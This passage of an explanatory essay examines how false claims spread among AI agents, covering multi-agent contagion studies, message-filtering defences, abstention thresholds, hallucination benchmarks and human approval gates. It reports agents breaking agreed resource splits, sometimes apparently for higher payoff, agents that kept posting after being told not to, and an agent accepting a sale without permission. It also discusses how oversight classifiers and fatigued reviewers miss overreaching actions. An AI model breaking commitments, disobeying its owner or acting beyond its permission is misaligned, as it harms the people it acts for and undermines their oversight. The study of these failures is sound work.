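The bracket is the chance that the rumour dies out after reaching one contact. Either that contact never spreads it (1 − p), or the contact does but the resulting line of spreaders eventually dies out (ps). This has to happen for all N contacts, so the bracket is raised to the power N. In the example with R = 1.2, N is 4 and p is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which gives s ≈ 0.60, so about three in five such errors die out by chance. An owner whose agent has made a few harmless mistakes therefore can't conclude that R is below 1.

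An error that takes off spreads more slowly as more agents hold it. At R = 1.2, once about a sixth of a holder's contacts already have the error, the holder passes it to only one new agent on average.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) tested the multiplication on a real model in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They connected six copies of Grok 4.3, gave them 36 invented two-choice questions, and planted a false answer in one copy. When that copy had two neighbours, an average of 0.667 neighbours adopted the false answer. The average rose to 1.333 with four neighbours and 1.667 with five. A third of the exposed neighbours adopted it in each case, so the spread grew only because more agents received it.

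That constant third came from the design. Niu and colleagues showed each agent a reliability score for its own source and a score of 0.80 for the neighbour's claim. Two of the six sources scored below 0.80, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore supports the role of k but gives no estimate of a for ordinary claims. It also shows how averages can mislead. With five neighbours, R in the first round was well above 1, yet the error reached only a third of the other agents in the twelve tasks that the researchers followed to the end. The rest never adopted it because their own sources scored 0.80 or higher.

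### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same k, a and c for every agent. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three network layouts and finds that the risk of an error downstream depends on what a particular sender and receiver exchange, rather than on a steady one-way flow. A recipient with the current plan open will treat Ana's old date differently from one that has only the message.

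Stored errors make k hard to count, because an agent that saves the wrong date may repeat it months later to somebody who wasn't a contact when the error began. One wrong entry in a shared FAQ, like the one that DigitalMe's questions and answers feed into, can reach everyone who connects an agent to it. Corrections can also be temporary. In the full version of Niu and colleagues' model, an agent that loses its record of a correction becomes open to the error again. That could easily happen if an owner corrects an agent in conversation but the old note stays in its memory file.

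Claims can also travel in loops. Dev's agent could tell Ana's agent that the launch is on 14 March, and Ana's agent might count this as support for its own old note, even though the date came from that note. Repetition makes an agent more likely to adopt a claim even without a full loop. If each message independently has a 50% chance of persuading a recipient, two messages have a 75% chance and three have an 87.5% chance, even though all three may come from the same note.

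An average k hides hubs, the few agents that talk to very many others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied deliberately planted content and found that a fifth of the affected agents caused 62% of the onward spread.

Finally, the formula assumes that the claim stays the same, which Zeng's small model already casts doubt on. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) ran texts through repeated machine translation and found that longer chains distorted them more, though tighter instructions and less randomness in the model's choice of words reduced the distortion. People may not notice it. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found texts that had been retold from one AI to another 100 times more polished and credible than the originals, although the facts had degraded.

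*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites earlier models of learning in which each learner sees only the previous learner's output. These models predict that content drifts towards what the learners already expect, so an odd but true detail would be more likely to disappear than a plausible false one. Rewording also makes an error harder to withdraw, because a search for the original sentence will miss the rewritten copies.

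### A false notice planted in six teams

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed single false claims through working teams of agents in *From Spark to Fire*. They count a claim as adopted if an agent's output implies it or depends on it. The output depends on the claim if the agent's conclusion would no longer stand with the claim removed from what the agent had read.

The claims can be false in two ways. Some contradict the facts, as the March date did. Others contradict the material the agent was using or have no support in it, such as a figure that an agent attributes to a report that doesn't contain it.

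The researchers built teams of three or four agents in six popular software frameworks, with roles such as planner, coder and reviewer. They gave the agent that starts the work a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. Including a reviewer did not reliably stop the spread.

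An outdated notice is very similar to Ana's January note, but this one had an unusually strong influence because Xie and colleagues put it in the first agent's standing instructions, which a model is supposed to follow. That makes it more like an error in an owner's own configuration files than a message from another agent.

When they instead inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the team's final product in fewer than 12% of runs for most combinations of framework and task, and in 47% in the worst case. After they reworded the claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

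So the chance of adoption, a, depended heavily on how official the claim looked. An agent that answers in Ana's name about Ana's own launch looks about as official as a source can, so recipients will probably treat its mistakes more like the reworded claims than the plain ones.

Xie and colleagues also varied when they corrected the error. On average, the agents had produced 1.0 rounds of work on the false claim when the correction came at step two, 2.9 when it came at step four, and 3.9 when it came at step six. These numbers measure how much tainted work had built up, so they indicate how much somebody would have to redo, but they do not measure whether the correction worked.

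### A threshold for networks with hubs

To describe the growth, Xie and colleagues use a model that goes round by round. An agent that doesn't yet hold the error gets one chance to adopt it from each agent it hears from that does, with probability β each time. An agent that holds the error drops it in a given round with probability δ. Starting from a small seed, the error grows if:

βρ(A) > δ

A is a table that records which agents hear from which others. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly those connections reinforce one another. If every agent hears from k others, ρ(A) is k, and the condition becomes kβ/δ > 1. The ratio kβ/δ is the reproduction number again, except that an error now lasts 1/δ rounds on average and can spread in each one.

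ρ(A) is a better measure than the average number of contacts because it accounts for the effect of hubs. In a star, where one central agent exchanges messages with four others, the five agents have an average of 1.6 contacts each, but ρ(A) is 2. The error spreads as if every agent had two contacts, because it keeps returning to the centre and going out again.

The threshold can also mislead, because a team can stay below it and still be almost entirely wrong. A one-way chain has no route back to an earlier agent, so its ρ(A) is 0 and the condition never predicts growth. Yet when Xie and colleagues sent a meaningless codeword down a chain of five agents to calibrate their model, it reached 92% of them. Each agent that had the codeword passed it to only one other, but that was enough in such a short chain. The researchers treat the condition as a rough guide for early analysis, not a calibrated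 forecast.

### Chains, stars and meshes

In the chain layouts, the planted notice spread one agent at a time, which leaves time to intervene. In the star layouts, the number of adopters jumped as soon as the central agent accepted the notice and sent it to all the workers. In the mesh layouts, where every agent reads the whole conversation, the notice had spread to almost every agent by the third message.

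The starting point of a false claim mattered most in star networks, where workers heard from each other only through a central agent. In both star frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, a false claim that began with the central agent infected the whole team. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A worker's claim did not reach the other workers if the central agent ignored it.

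In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), at Google and MIT, report more favourable results for central agents. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team layout with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets, and measured how much each layout multiplied errors compared with a single agent. The factor was 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, 5.1 for teams that combined a coordinator with direct contact between workers, 7.8 for teams of equals, and 17.2 for agents that worked separately and had their results merged at the end.

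The factor of 17.2 cannot come from errors spreading between agents, since those agents never exchanged messages. They made the same mistakes, and nobody removed them before merging the results. Kim and colleagues also found that the factor did not significantly predict a team's performance once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. Their figures support checking results before using them, but don't establish how much damage errors do by spreading.

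Together, the two papers suggest that a hub limits errors when it checks what other agents send, but spreads its own errors. Among personal agents, the hub is usually the agent of the person everybody asks. Ana's agent is the hub for launch dates, and at Every, Austin's agent Montaigne is the hub for questions about growth. These agents supply answers and have no particular duty to check anyone else's. Their errors therefore start at the centre, which was the worst case in the experiments with star-shaped networks.

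Cutting connections can limit the spread of errors, but it also leaves agents with fewer answers to compare. Niu and colleagues calculate this trade-off for 32 agents whose sources are each right 65% of the time. An agent that takes a majority vote needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With that many neighbours and an illustrative rate of contact, errors multiply once the chance that an agent adopts an error exceeds about 52%. Above that level, no layout of connections can both make agents 90% accurate and keep errors from multiplying.

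In Niu and colleagues' calculation, extra connections improve accuracy only if the sources are independent. Carla asked several agents about the launch, but all their answers came from one note, so the extra connections didn't make what she learned more accurate. The drawbacks of extra connections remain even without this benefit, so dense networks look worse for personal agents than the calculation suggests.

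An agent can have a long contact list and still have a low k. Niu and colleagues show that if each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its contacts, adding contacts does not change the threshold. An agent that announces every update to its whole list has a k as large as the list, while the k of an agent that speaks only when asked a question is set by the number of questions. Owners can choose either behavior without giving up any contacts.

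More contact can also help a correction spread. In Rovira's model, people who reject a rumour become fact-checkers, and a spreader who meets one stops spreading it. In simulations with 10,000 people, the number who ended up free of the rumour depended mainly on the share who checked. The number of contacts had little effect on that outcome, but it changed how long the process took. Rovira assumes that fact-checkers are always right and that everyone mixes freely, and neither assumption would hold for agents that share an outdated source.

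### Blocking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that sits between the agents and reads each message before delivery. It splits the message into single claims and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record and returns any that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. If the sender keeps returning the same claim, the system eventually drops it and delivers the rest of the message so the work doesn't stall.

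Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The system has three settings for handling them. On "speed", it passes them on with a warning that they are uncertain and keeps them out of the confirmed record. On "balanced", it looks for outside evidence if the claim comes from a hub, and on "strict", it does so for every such claim.

The table compares these settings with self-reflection, in which each agent rereads and revises its own message before sending it. The figures are averages over plain and reworded false claims. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes, and their number largely determines the cost of running it.

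| Defence | Runs whose result was free of the false claim | Tokens per usable, clean result | Seconds per usable, clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

The speed setting provides most of the benefit and uses the fewest tokens. Moving to strict raises the average share of clean runs by five percentage points but nearly triples the tokens. Some cases are weaker than the averages suggest: when LangGraph teams received a false claim in the form of a security warning, even the strict setting kept only 77% of runs clean.

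Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but removed the ability to block messages, only 3% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no defence. Blocking too much also fails. A rival method that withholds whole messages kept 79% of runs clean, but only 11% produced a clean, usable result.

The defence lowers a, the chance of passing the error on in one round, in the simple formula. In LangGraph teams with the speed setting, the estimate of a fell from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that ended up with the error fell from 80% to 18%.

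Two features of the test would be hard to reproduce for Ana. The system could look up disputed claims in a collection of facts that the researchers had built, so the right answer was often available. It also read every message in the team. If it had access to the current plan, it would have blocked the March date as soon as Ana's agent tried to send it. Without the plan, the system on its speed setting would have let the date through with a warning, which a recipient in a hurry can ignore.

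### REPA and the response of each agent

These estimates all describe a team as a whole. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from individual agents instead. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), measures how each agent reacts to an error and uses those measurements to predict how much the error will change the team's final answer.

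For these measurements, the researchers run a team of agents twice on the same question with the same settings, once as normal and once after editing an error into the input, such as a changed name or date. The normal run serves only as a comparison, so it does not have to be correct. Another model then reads what went into and came out of each agent in both runs and scores the differences from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error: factual mistakes, made-up information, departures from the source and irrelevant content.

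From many such pairs, REPA estimates two things for each agent:

x_in = A·f

x_out = M·x_in

Here f lists the changes that reach the agent, from the planted error and from the agents before it. A describes how much of those changes ends up in the agent's input, and M describes how much a changed input alters its output. (This A is unrelated to the table of connections in Xie and colleagues' threshold.) A and M are grids of numbers rather than single numbers because a factual mistake that goes into an agent may come out partly as an invention.

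An agent may pass on little of an error because it hardly sees the error among its other inputs, or because it sees the error and rejects it. Separating the two helps show where to add evidence. An agent that sees the error and repeats it is a good place to add some, while more evidence would do little for an agent that never sees the error.

An invented example with single numbers shows how REPA combines the estimates. Suppose a planted error changes the first agent's output by 0.8. Half of that change reaches the second agent's input (A = 0.5), which changes by 0.4. If M is 0.7, the second agent's output changes by 0.28. A third agent with the same values would reduce this to about 0.1, so the error would be fading. If A times M were above 1, the error would grow at each hop. If an error can reach the final answer by several routes, REPA adds up their contributions. It uses its prediction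 for each agent to calculate the next, so once it has the estimates, it needs only the size of the original change and the layout of the team.

Yu and colleagues tested this on teams in six layouts, using three Qwen models of different sizes. They compared REPA's predictions with the measured effects by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put their items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original one and ignores the agents in between.

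REPA predicts the order of the effects much better than their size. Its average error in size was 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. The pattern was the same on ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' benchmark. Its 1,500 questions come from seven subjects, such as DNA and blockchain, and three existing sets of questions that require several facts. Rank correlations averaged 0.81 across the ten subjects and sets. For photosynthesis the correlation was 0.82, but the predicted sizes were off by 0.39 on average. REPA can therefore help someone decide which team layout is most at risk, but it estimates the damage poorly.

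The scores behind the 0.84 are also open to doubt. The scoring model received a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. Yu and colleagues checked the scoring, but the check used a different procedure, and they acknowledge that it does not validate the earlier scores.

The most relevant finding for personal agents, which doesn't depend on these predictions, is that an error lowers accuracy far more when all the agents receive it. When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the agents' shared input, the teams' accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they put it into one agent's input, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points. Most of these errors died out, whereas Xie and colleagues' outdated notice spread.

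The likely reason is that the other agents in these teams still had a clean copy of the question and its documents, while nothing in Xie and colleagues' teams was certain to contradict the notice. If so, a wrong document that all the agents consult is a much bigger problem than one wrong answer among agents that have their own sources. Using a bigger model didn't remove the difference. The largest of the three models was the most accurate on unaltered questions in every layout, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong.

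REPA can also help choose which agent should get extra evidence. Yu and colleagues retrieved passages relevant to each question and gave them to the one agent REPA selected. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over teams without retrieved passages and used 16% more tokens. Giving the same passages to every agent used far more tokens. Compared with giving them only to REPA's choice, it was 2 points more accurate with the smallest model, clearly better with the middle-sized one, and 4 points less accurate with the largest. These tests used questions without planted errors, so the gain reflects better answers in general and doesn't measure how many spreading errors the evidence would stop.

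### One team, one task

In all these experiments, researchers designed the agents to work together on one task. The researchers knew which agents would talk to each other, could read every message, and could mark the final product right or wrong. None of these conditions holds for personal agents with different owners. Their contacts change, no single operator reads all their messages, and an old answer can stay in memory long after the conversation that produced it.

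This could bias the results in either direction. Agents in a team are supposed to build on each other's work, so they are probably quicker to adopt a claim than a stranger's agent would be. But a stranger's agent often has no document to check the claim against, and whoever notices the problem may be several agents away from its source.

Ana could run her own agent with and without the January note and compare its answers, much as Yu and colleagues did, but she couldn't do this with Ben's agent or Carla's because she can't see what goes into them. Realistic values of a and c for agents like theirs have to come from live networks whose agents belong to different people.

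## Whether agents can be made to answer only what they know

If Ana's agent had told Ben's that it didn't know the launch date, Ben's agent would have had no wrong date to pass on. At a reproduction number of 0.8, stopping an error at the first agent keeps an average of four others from passing it on. But an agent can't reliably tell its wrong answers from its right ones, so any rule that makes it withhold wrong answers will also make it withhold some right ones.

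### The price of "I don't know"

In a hypothetical case, Ana's agent gets 100 questions and would answer 90 of them correctly. If it answers everything, it sends out ten wrong answers. It could instead estimate how likely each draft is to be right and abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold.

With a loose threshold of 50%, it might withhold eight drafts, five wrong and three right, and let another five wrong answers go out. With a strict threshold of 90%, it might withhold 30 drafts, eight of them wrong. Only two wrong answers go out, but Ana has to deal with 30 questions, 22 of which her agent had already answered correctly.

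The loose threshold gives up three right answers to stop five wrong ones, which is a good trade almost anywhere. Moving to the strict one gives up 19 more right answers to stop three more wrong ones. That pays only if a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as a right answer does good. More generally, if a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining counts as zero, the agent should answer only when its chance p of being right satisfies:

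p > L/(1 + L)

At L = 1 the threshold is 50%, and at L = 9 it is 90%. The same agent needs different thresholds for different questions. A colleague who gets the wrong meeting room can try the one next door, while a caterer who gets the wrong launch date may buy food for 200 people.

The agent's estimates also have to be informative. If they were unrelated to the truth, withholding 30 drafts would stop only three wrong answers and lose 27 right ones. At least one model's estimates are informative. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B made far fewer errors on questions where its confidence was high (the correlation between confidence and error rate was −0.97). But when it could choose to abstain, it mostly kept answering unless its confidence was below about 39%. By the rule above, that threshold makes sense only if a wrong answer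 does less than two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

The researchers then gave Gemma explicit thresholds, and it abstained more as the threshold rose. It gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the proper weight, which made it somewhat too cautious. An owner can therefore shift an agent's threshold with an instruction, but the agent may not apply the exact threshold it was given.

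### How often models guess

The best-known comparison of models on this point comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The firm revised the questions in October 2026.

Its "hallucination rate" has a narrower meaning than the name suggests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

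incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question that the model got right. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to the remaining questions, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong.

The leading models differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and, at high effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

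Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table uses these to show roughly how each model would do on 100 questions. It also adds Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
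|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Which of these models would make the best personal agent depends on L. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, and Fable 5.2 comes first with 67. If a wrong answer cancels five right ones, Argon leads with about 38, followed by Carbon with 33, Fable with 19 and Opus with −20. An owner whose agent mostly talks to people who can't check its answers would have reason to prefer a model that guesses less, even if it answers fewer questions correctly.

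A model can abstain more often without becoming less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. This gives some support to Gell's hope that models will just get better, although the newer GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

The rate also depends on the test conditions. Argon's rate was 15% on the older questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Carbon's falls from 11% to 4% at medium effort. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

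A bigger limitation here is that AA-Omniscience tests general knowledge and has no questions about an agent's owner. A model that admits it doesn't know a point of tax law may also admit that it can't find a delivery time in Ana's files, but the test doesn't establish that. Even an agent that never guessed would have sent the wrong date for Ana's launch, because a note in its files gave the wrong day.

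### What customisation adds

Memory and personal data let an agent answer questions that no general model could, but they also create new ways for it to be wrong based on what looks like good evidence.

The outdated note is the simplest case. It helps if an agent can notice that a later fact replaces an earlier one and work out which of two dated statements is current. LongMemEval, for example, tests reasoning about time and updates to knowledge, along with finding facts and combining them across conversations. But such tests can only measure how a system handles an update it has received, and nobody told Ana's agent that she had changed the date in the team's plan.

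Preferences are harder to get right than dates because the agent often has to infer them. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences that users state from those inferred from their behaviour. Stated preferences are usually more informative but scarce, so developers often rely on inference. The paper also separates habits such as tone and style of reasoning, which are often stable, from interests and opinions, which vary more with context.

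In this account, an agent acts on an estimate of its owner's preferences and refines that estimate using what happens next. What the owner does during a task shows what they want at that moment, but it also goes into the long-term record, so a passing interest can be recorded as a lasting preference. Suppose Ana spends a week asking about vegan menus because one guest is vegan. Her agent may save "prefers vegan catering". When Dev's agent asks what food she wants at the launch, her agent answers confidently, based on that saved note. If Ana then accepts the vegan menu to save time, her agent may count that as confirmation.

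An agent also has to guess what its owner would agree to. When Muse accepted a low offer for Matt Robb's keyboard, it may have known everything it needed to about the keyboard but, if Robb's account is right, it lacked his permission. *DelegationBench* (2026) measures when agents should ask before acting, and treats missing permission and missing information as separate problems. They need separate remedies because an agent can look up a fact by itself, but not permission that nobody has given. *AgentAbstain* (2026) extends abstention tests to agents that use tools, and includes stopping in the middle of a task, which matters because an agent may not discover what it lacks until it has started.

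*DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious proposal for testing how well an agent represents a person. It proposes evaluating the platforms on which people build agents that work for outside clients in one person's name, such as a programmer's agent that takes on coding jobs. Its eight dimensions include how easily an owner can set up an agent, whether clients can find it, how good its work is and whether it improves with experience.

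Two of the eight, expertise inheritance and service continuity, directly concern faithful answers. To test expertise inheritance, evaluators would run the same model on new tasks with and without the owner's materials and see whether the materials improve its work. They wouldn't help an agent that only imitates the owner's way of speaking. Service continuity concerns old agreements. Li and colleagues give the example of a request on day 50 that depends on an agreement from day 3, a permission that changed on day 20 and a dispute from day 45. Evaluators would judge what the agent does about the agreement, since an agent can recite one correctly and still break it. They would also rely on files and independent records, not the agent's own report that it had finished a job.

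DelegateEval is a careful description of what to measure, but Li and colleagues haven't yet built the dataset, test environment or scoring rules, or tried it on any model. It therefore provides no evidence on how faithful today's agents are.

### Agreements that fall apart between two agents

Even two agents with perfect information can make an error together. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had its own budget and private projects. A project might need three units of wood and two of stone, and earn 50 points. Each agent could send the other up to five messages, and then both placed their orders at the same time. If the two orders together exceeded the supply of any resource, both agents got nothing. Each game had four rounds.

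The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in every combination. Yao and colleagues used only puzzles that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

In games where the agents' interests conflicted most, pairs that could exchange messages earned 63% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18% for pairs that couldn't. Still, the agents ordered too much in 15.7% of the 2,880 rounds, and in 24.7% of rounds in those high-conflict games.

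Many of these failures came after the agents had agreed on a split. Yao and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it found a broken agreement in 41.7% of the rounds with excessive orders. The agents' private notes show how this happened. Some agents proposed a split, had it accepted, and then calculated their order without referring to it. Others dropped the agreed plan when they noticed an order that would pay them more.

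In another 120 games, Yao and colleagues showed a pair of models each other's projects from the start. The share of rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other's situation fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, and excessive orders fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. Broken agreements hardly changed, falling only from 14.8% to 13.8%. The agents also became more likely to stick with a poor split from the previous round.

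So better information fixes misunderstandings but does little for broken promises. Abstention doesn't help with those either, because a message like "I'll take six stone" may accurately describe the plan when the agent sends it and become wrong only when the agent orders eight. Ana's agent could likewise agree with Ben's on a Thursday rehearsal and then put it in Ana's calendar for Friday. A more promising remedy is to save the agreed terms in a fixed form and have an ordinary program compare them with the action before it goes through. Yao and colleagues suggest support of this general kind but did not test it.

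Agents also gave in easily. When one agent explicitly proposed what the other should take, Sonnet accepted 44% of the proposals, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. Most of these proposals came in the first message, before either side had explained what it needed. A personal agent that gives in this way could commit its owner to whatever the other side suggests first.

None of the three models was a flagship, and much stronger ones exist now, so the percentages may be out of date. The judge's labels agreed only moderately with human readers' labels. Because the game rewarded each agent for its own projects, some agents may have broken agreements deliberately, though that leaves the recipients no better off.

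### Giving the agent a smaller job

If an agent can't reliably judge its own answers, its owner can limit what it answers. Li and colleagues leave this to the owner, who sets the services the agent offers, the knowledge it uses and the limits on its data. An ordinary owner can set four kinds of limit, but none prevents every error.

**Listed sources.** The agent may answer only from named documents, such as the team's current plan. Restricting its access works better than instructing it, since Every's agents kept posting in group conversations after people told them not to. The restriction would have kept out the January note, but the agent could still misread the plan. It could also invent a date, unless it has to quote the passage it used and a program checks that the passage exists. If the plan is wrong, every agent that relies on it will be wrong too, which in Yu and colleagues' experiments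 did far more damage than an error that reached one agent.

An owner can limit an agent to listed topics. Ana might let her agent answer questions about dates and venues and refer everything else to her, much as DigitalMe can flag gaps for an employee to fill. This keeps the agent away from areas where she has given it little information, but it doesn't prevent wrong answers on permitted topics, such as the launch date. Some questions also involve both permitted and excluded topics. For example, "Can we still move the date without losing the deposit?" is about both dates and money.

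Each memory can carry an expiry date, after which the agent has to look the fact up again or abstain. Li and colleagues make a related distinction between things that change quickly, such as a client's budget or a one-time permission, and working methods that stay useful for years. They would keep the things that change quickly in a store that the agent can query and update. An expiry date limits how long an error lasts but doesn't prevent it. If a fact is equally likely to change on any day of a note's life, a 30-day limit leaves an outdated note in use for 15 days on average. With a shorter limit, the agent has to look up more facts that haven't changed.

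Expiry limits can also fail when one agent copies another's notes. If Ana's agent saves the date on 10 January with a 30-day limit, the note expires on 9 February. But if Ben's agent asks on 8 February and gives its own copy 30 days, it keeps the old date until 10 March. To prevent this, Ana's agent would have to include the expiry date in its answer. Preferences are even harder to handle, because a note such as "prefers vegan catering" doesn't show when it stopped being true, or whether it ever was.

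An agent can be required to leave any commitment to its owner. It may discuss a price, a meeting or an extension, but only the owner can accept one. If the owner's and client's wishes conflict, Li and colleagues propose that the agent ask for clarification, negotiate or request a decision, and record what happens to existing commitments. If Muse had followed such a rule, it could not have agreed to Robb's sale without him. The rule would not have covered the message "Yep I'm here!", which kept the buyer waiting but committed Robb to nothing. It also would not have covered Ana's launch date, because her agent only stated a fact, which Ben's agent relied on when it paid a deposit.

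Referral also moves work back to the owner. In the invented example, Ana received 30 of every 100 questions under the strict threshold. If DigitalMe had referred the same share of its 158 questions, the presenter would have had about 47 to answer while giving the talk.

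## What owners catch when they approve answers before sending

An approval gate requires less work from an owner than a referral does, because the agent still writes the answer and the owner only has to read and approve it. The agent that posted wrong advice on Meta's forum did so without this approval. Approval might not have helped, though, because in most studies of approval gates, people approved a large share of what they should have stopped.

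### When the agent asks, and what the owner sees

An agent needs a rule for when to stop and ask its owner for approval. The simplest rule is to ask before every message, but most products decide by the type of action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers in the company's programming agent. The first two, reading or searching files and making edits inside the project, don't need approval. The user can review and reverse those edits. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that checks proposed actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent turns to the user. A personal agent could have similar tiers. It could access the calendar and draft messages freely, but stop for a check before sending anything to an outsider.

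Approval prompts vary a lot in what they show the owner. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of designs that ask for approval, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Some ask only "Allow this action?", so the user has to guess what the action is.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a better approval prompt helps. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about email, documents and purchasing, and half of the proposed actions broke a restriction the user had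 set.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full history | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

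With better prompts, people approved fewer than half as many forbidden actions, but they also refused a few more legitimate ones. The fullest prompt appeared to work better than the next fullest, but the data are also compatible with no difference between them. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions.

For a reply in the owner's name, a prompt of this kind would show the question, the recipient, and the passage the agent relied on, with its date. Adding "from a note saved in January" to the answer "14 March" gives the owner a reason to pause. However, Hossain and colleagues tested whether people notice a broken rule, not whether they notice a false fact.

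### A hundred answers a day

An owner can catch more errors by reviewing fewer answers. Suppose an agent drafts 100 answers a day and five are wrong. An owner who reads all 100 notices 40% of the errors, catching two and missing three. Another owner reads only the 20 riskiest answers, which include four of the wrong ones, and lets the other 80 go out unread. With less to read, this owner notices 90% of the errors in those 20 and catches 3.6 on average, so only 1.4 get through. At 33 seconds per answer, the second owner spends 11 minutes a day on approvals instead of 55.

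The result depends on how well the agent, or some other program, ranks the answers by risk. If the 20 answers include only three errors, the second owner catches 2.7 on average, which is still better than reading everything. If they include two, the owner catches 1.8, which is slightly worse than reading everything. Twenty answers picked at random would include one error on average, and the owner would catch 0.9.

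*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) develops a fuller version for coding agents. Turan collected 125 possible actions, choosing mostly hard cases, and labelled each as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. A language model gave most of them a risk score from 0 to 100, and fixed rules scored the clear cases. Turan then varied the score above which an action went to a simulated reviewer. Turan assumed this reviewer would catch every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then lose two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%.

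With a capacity of 25 reviews, the simulated reviewer reached that floor at the 65th review. When all 125 actions were sent for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. With a capacity of 50, sending 72% of actions worked best, cutting the share of dangerous actions that got through from 39% to 22%.

The simulation involved no people, so it can't establish that reviewers tire in the way it assumes. Turan says that the advantage of reviewing less follows from this assumed fatigue. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake.

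Turan's more useful finding is that the model ranked the hard cases poorly. It could catch every dangerous action only by sending practically every safe one for review too. The right ranking is also unclear. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

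Ranking seems easier in ordinary work. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real sessions, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. But it flags actions such as deletions, leaks and changes to shared systems, and a polite reply with the wrong date is none of these. Ranking answers would require other signals, such as the agent's confidence, the age of the note it used, or whether the recipient can check the answer.

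### Whether fewer prompts get more attention

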